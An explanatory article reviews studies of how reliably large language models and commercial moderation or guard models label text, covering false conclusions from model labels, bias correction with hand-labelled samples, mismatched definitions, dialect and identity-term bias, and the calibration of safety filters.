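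ChatGPT outperformed the crowd workers but was still unreliable. Even when it only had to label texts as relevant or irrelevant, its accuracy ranged from 59 to 83% across four sets of texts. Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts where two trained annotators agreed, which was 79% of texts on average. The excluded texts were presumably harder.

Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label to 91% of texts at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one, making it more consistent than the trained annotators. But two runs of one model share the same faults, so their agreement does not show that the labels are correct. For example, a classifier that labels every review containing "sent back" as negative will give those reviews the same label on every run, including the ones it gets wrong.

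### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested what happens when researchers use a model's labels to test hypotheses. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. About nine in ten of the prompts were zero-shot. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos.

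They ran each test with human labels and with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of each error for four of the models and for labels chosen at random.

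| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so for GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2 = 31.2%. The risk could be high even when the labels were accurate. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

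The name "LLM hacking" alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A dishonest researcher who could choose among all the tested models and prompts would have found a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. The figure was still 69.7% when the choice was limited to the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

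Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusions count as opposite even though the evidence is nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but were still frequent far from it. The study may understate the risk because it left out texts on which the human annotators disagreed.

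The newest models in the study date from 2025. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ enough to affect scientific conclusions, so choosing a model by its score doesn't remove the problem.

### How accurate labels can bias a comparison

Suppose two shops each have 1,000 reviews, of which 200 are negative. Shop A has a generous returns policy, and 80 of its happy customers mention that they "sent back" something. A classifier labels those 80 reviews negative and gets everything else right. Its accuracy across both shops is 96%, but it labels 28% of shop A's reviews negative and 20% of shop B's. The difference is about four standard errors, so a researcher would confidently report that shop A's customers are less satisfied.

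If a share $s$ of the reviews is truly negative, the share that the classifier labels negative is

$$m = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of negative reviews it recognises and $b$ is the share of positive reviews it wrongly calls negative. For shop A, this is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The false difference appears because $b$ is 0.1 for shop A and zero for shop B. Labelling more reviews would make matters worse, because the standard error would shrink while the bias stayed at 8 points.

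If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both shops, the classifier won't create a false difference, but it will shrink a real one to $a - b$ times its size. With $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.1, a real difference of 10 points becomes 8, which is easier to miss.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

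### Correcting the bias with a hand-labelled sample

A researcher can estimate the bias by labelling a random sample of the texts by hand, and then subtract it. Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces the classifier's label $Q_i$ for each text with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = Q_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - Q_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the hand label, $R_i$ is 1 for texts in the sample and 0 for the rest, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text enters the sample. The full method replaces $Q_i$ with a prediction from a second model, which learns from the hand labels.

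If the researcher draws 100 of shop A's 1,000 reviews at random, $\pi_i$ is 0.1. On average, the sample will contain 8 of the 80 errors. Each one contributes (0 − 1)/0.1 = −10, which makes −80 in total, or −0.08 per review. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.28 gives the true share, 0.20. A sample with 5 errors would give 0.23, and one with 11 would give 0.17. The estimate's standard error is about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for an estimate from the 100 hand labels alone, so the classifier's labels still add some information. Wang and Li report that keeping the model's probabilities, instead of only its top label, can make such corrected estimates more efficient.

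The correction works however biased the classifier is, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. Checking only the lowest-confidence labels breaks this rule because it leaves high-confidence errors out of the sample.

Baumann and colleagues tested the remedies and found that replacing some of the model's labels with hand labels still gave false differences in 30 to 38% of cases. A corrected method brought this down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand labels, but the corrections also raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 hand labels and no model had the lowest overall risk, about 20%. That figure may be too optimistic for large collections, because some of the datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts and the hand-labelled sample therefore included much of the data used to reach the conclusion it was checked against.

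Rare categories need more hand labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an application in which 13% of postings belonged to the category of interest and the model missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of the misses, and the precision of the correction would depend on those few. The model's misses caused all of the bias, so checking only the postings it had flagged would not have reduced the bias.

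Hand labels can't repair a badly defined category. In a simulation in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete codebook (the written rules for labelling) left a bias that correction with hand labels could not remove, even as the model's error rate approached zero. One would expect this if the people labelling the sample follow the same incomplete rules as the model.

### Errors that a better prompt doesn't repair

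In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied whether a better definition in the prompt corrects a model's mistakes. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Mistral models, on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The texts came from Twitter, a gaming chat, a forum and comments on Fox News stories. Each dataset had its own definition of toxic, offensive or hateful language.

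The zero-shot prompt named the category without defining it. Other prompts added the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, or both. On average, these prompts corrected only 34.8% of the zero-shot errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models were not consistently easier to correct.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that nearly two-thirds of the errors resist any prompting strategy. An average rate across prompts doesn't show this, because different prompts may correct different errors. Judging by the number of cases, the average also includes prompts that give a definition from the wrong dataset.

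Still, even the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, while changing 11.3% of the labels. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the definition must have corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with a stated confidence of 60 to 70%, but only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%. A sequence of three prompts that added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider corrected only 8.5% of the high-confidence errors. Some of these errors may be correct answers to mislabelled examples, which a prompt should not change.

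Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's official definition. Zero-shot accuracy tended to be higher when the two were more similar, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between datasets. Accuracy had no positive correlation with how well a model could reproduce the texts from memory. A researcher can ask for such an explanation before labelling anything, which may show where the model's definition differs from the official one.

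### Confidence in the wrong definition

In another part of the study, the prompt contained a definition from a different dataset, such as a definition of hate speech for texts that annotators had labelled for general toxicity. The table gives average results, in per cent, for four of the six mismatched definitions.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed from zero-shot | Stated confidence |
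|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | – | 87.0 |
| The dataset's own | 82.0 | 11.3 | 88.1 |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | 82.6 | 17.5 | 90.6 |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | 78.5 | 23.1 | 88.1 |
| General toxicity | 81.1 | 9.2 | 85.0 |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4 | 13.3 | 88.5 |

The models followed the mismatched definitions. With the two hate speech definitions, which require an attack on a group, they labelled 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts as toxic. With the gaming definition, which covers any disruptive behaviour, they labelled 13 points too many. Their confidence hardly changed. Accuracy was slightly higher with one mismatched definition than with the right one, but the averages may not cover exactly the same datasets, since a definition can't be mismatched on its own dataset.

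Casanova and colleagues call the unchanged confidence a critical calibration failure, but they also explain why it is reasonable. A model estimates $p(y \mid x, d)$, the probability of label $y$ for text $x$ given the definition $d$ in the prompt. Suppose a player writes "uninstall the game, you're useless". A model can be 95% confident that the message is toxic under the gaming definition and 95% confident that it is not hateful under a definition of hate speech. Both answers are right, whichever definition the researcher should have used.

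Neither perfect calibration nor discarding low-confidence labels would therefore reveal a wrong definition. To find the mistake, someone has to label a sample according to the intended meaning and compare the results. The definition can matter more than the choice of model. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6 to 78.4% depending on the definition, but differed by about 5 points between models on average.

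### Identity terms, dialect and alarming words

A moderation system has to distinguish an attack on a group from a harmless post that mentions the group. To test whether a system relies on identity terms, researchers can swap one word in a harmless sentence, changing "my neighbour is a Muslim" to "my neighbour is a dentist", and compare the scores. To test whether it relies on dialect, they can compare the scores of posts with the same meaning in two dialects. To test whether it relies on alarming words, they can compare harmless questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones, because a filter that lets everything through would pass a test that had only harmless questions.

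Another way to test for dialect bias is to count how many harmless posts in each dialect a system flags, but this requires trustworthy labels. Casanova and colleagues note that the labels in Jigsaw, one of the datasets they used, tend to mark African American English as toxic, so a classifier with the same bias would appear accurate on it. They repeated their analysis of corrected errors on a Jigsaw dataset designed to reduce such bias, and the prompts still corrected fewer than half of the errors for every model.

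Older trained classifiers often associated identity terms, African American English and reclaimed slurs with toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five widely used commercial moderation services and found that they still had similar faults. The services relied heavily on identity terms, which led them to flag too many harmless posts in dialect, replies that opposed hate speech, and descriptive sentences with words such as "Jews" or "Muslims". It also led them to miss hate speech that used coded language and named no group, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people or people with disabilities.

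Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because the same word can express pride or contempt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the eight reliably matched the community's judgement, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general models, though all the models they name date from 2024 or earlier.

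Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. This is consistent with Casanova and colleagues' study, in which definitions helped slightly. Systems whose policy was not part of the prompt could not be steered at all.

The comparison between systems is rough because some of them do not classify posts as derogatory or non-derogatory. LlamaGuard 3, for example, reports only whether a post is unsafe and in what category, and Chance and Chang counted every unsafe verdict as "derogatory". A post with a reclaimed slur might therefore be counted as derogatory because of sexual content elsewhere in the post.

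### How well calibrated safety filters are

Chatbot developers use safety filters, also called guard models, to screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine such filters on 12 datasets. As each filter's confidence, they used the rescaled probabilities of the two permitted answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

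The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard on users' requests, and from 11.4 to 28.0% on chatbots' answers. Several filters gave most of their predictions a confidence of 90 to 100%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words and their harmful counterparts, the ECE ranged from 5.0 to 23.5%. These figures don't show how many harmless questions the filters blocked, because ECE combines false alarms with misses.

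The filters were also poorly calibrated on jailbreaks, requests written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. WildGuard recognised these well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Overconfidence, which Liu and colleagues present as the general problem, can't explain this result. A filter with that F1 score is wrong on at most about 13% of requests, and overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate. If both figures are right, WildGuard must have been underconfident on many of the jailbreaks.

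Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for filters that check chatbots' answers, while contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, worked better for users' requests. Contextual calibration corrects label bias, so the filters were probably miscalibrated in part because they favoured one of the two labels.

Badhe and colleagues found that two small prompted models were also overconfident when labelling toxicity. In Casanova and colleagues' study, zero-shot labels were right 80.3% of the time, but average stated confidence was 87.0%.

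### Finding the cause of an error

A real post that a moderation system mislabels usually contains several possible causes of the error. For example, every post in Chance and Chang's study contains a slur, so the errors don't show whether a system would have judged the same post differently without the slur.

Some researchers assign causes by reading the errors. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, did this for the texts that GPT-4 Turbo failed to classify in a set of 900 on election misinformation. With two examples per category in the prompt, 52.9% of the texts had no usable label, compared with 1.4% zero-shot. Most of these failures were answers in the wrong format, which a reader can verify. But the model gave no response to 13 texts, whichever prompt Madhavan and colleagues used, and they attribute this to safety filters or the limits of the model. One of these texts calls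 protesters "thugs", but they would need to run it again without that word to show whether the word mattered.

Annotators can also disagree about the right label for a real post, so a system that departs from the majority label on such a post may not have made an error. Gilardi and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out texts on which annotators disagreed, but a platform has to decide about those posts too. Chance and Chang kept them and used both a single label and the share of annotators who chose it.

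Controlled edits can show what causes a model's ratings to change in realistic tasks. Wang and Song had current models screen job applicants whose profiles mentioned little more than hobbies. Giving an applicant a celebrity's name raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points out of 10 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only the name differed, so it must have caused the change. In Wang and Song's labelling tasks, replacing names with a placeholder stopped the models from filling gaps with facts about the celebrity, but it made gender harder to label. Masking slurs in the same way would remove words that moderators need to judge a post.
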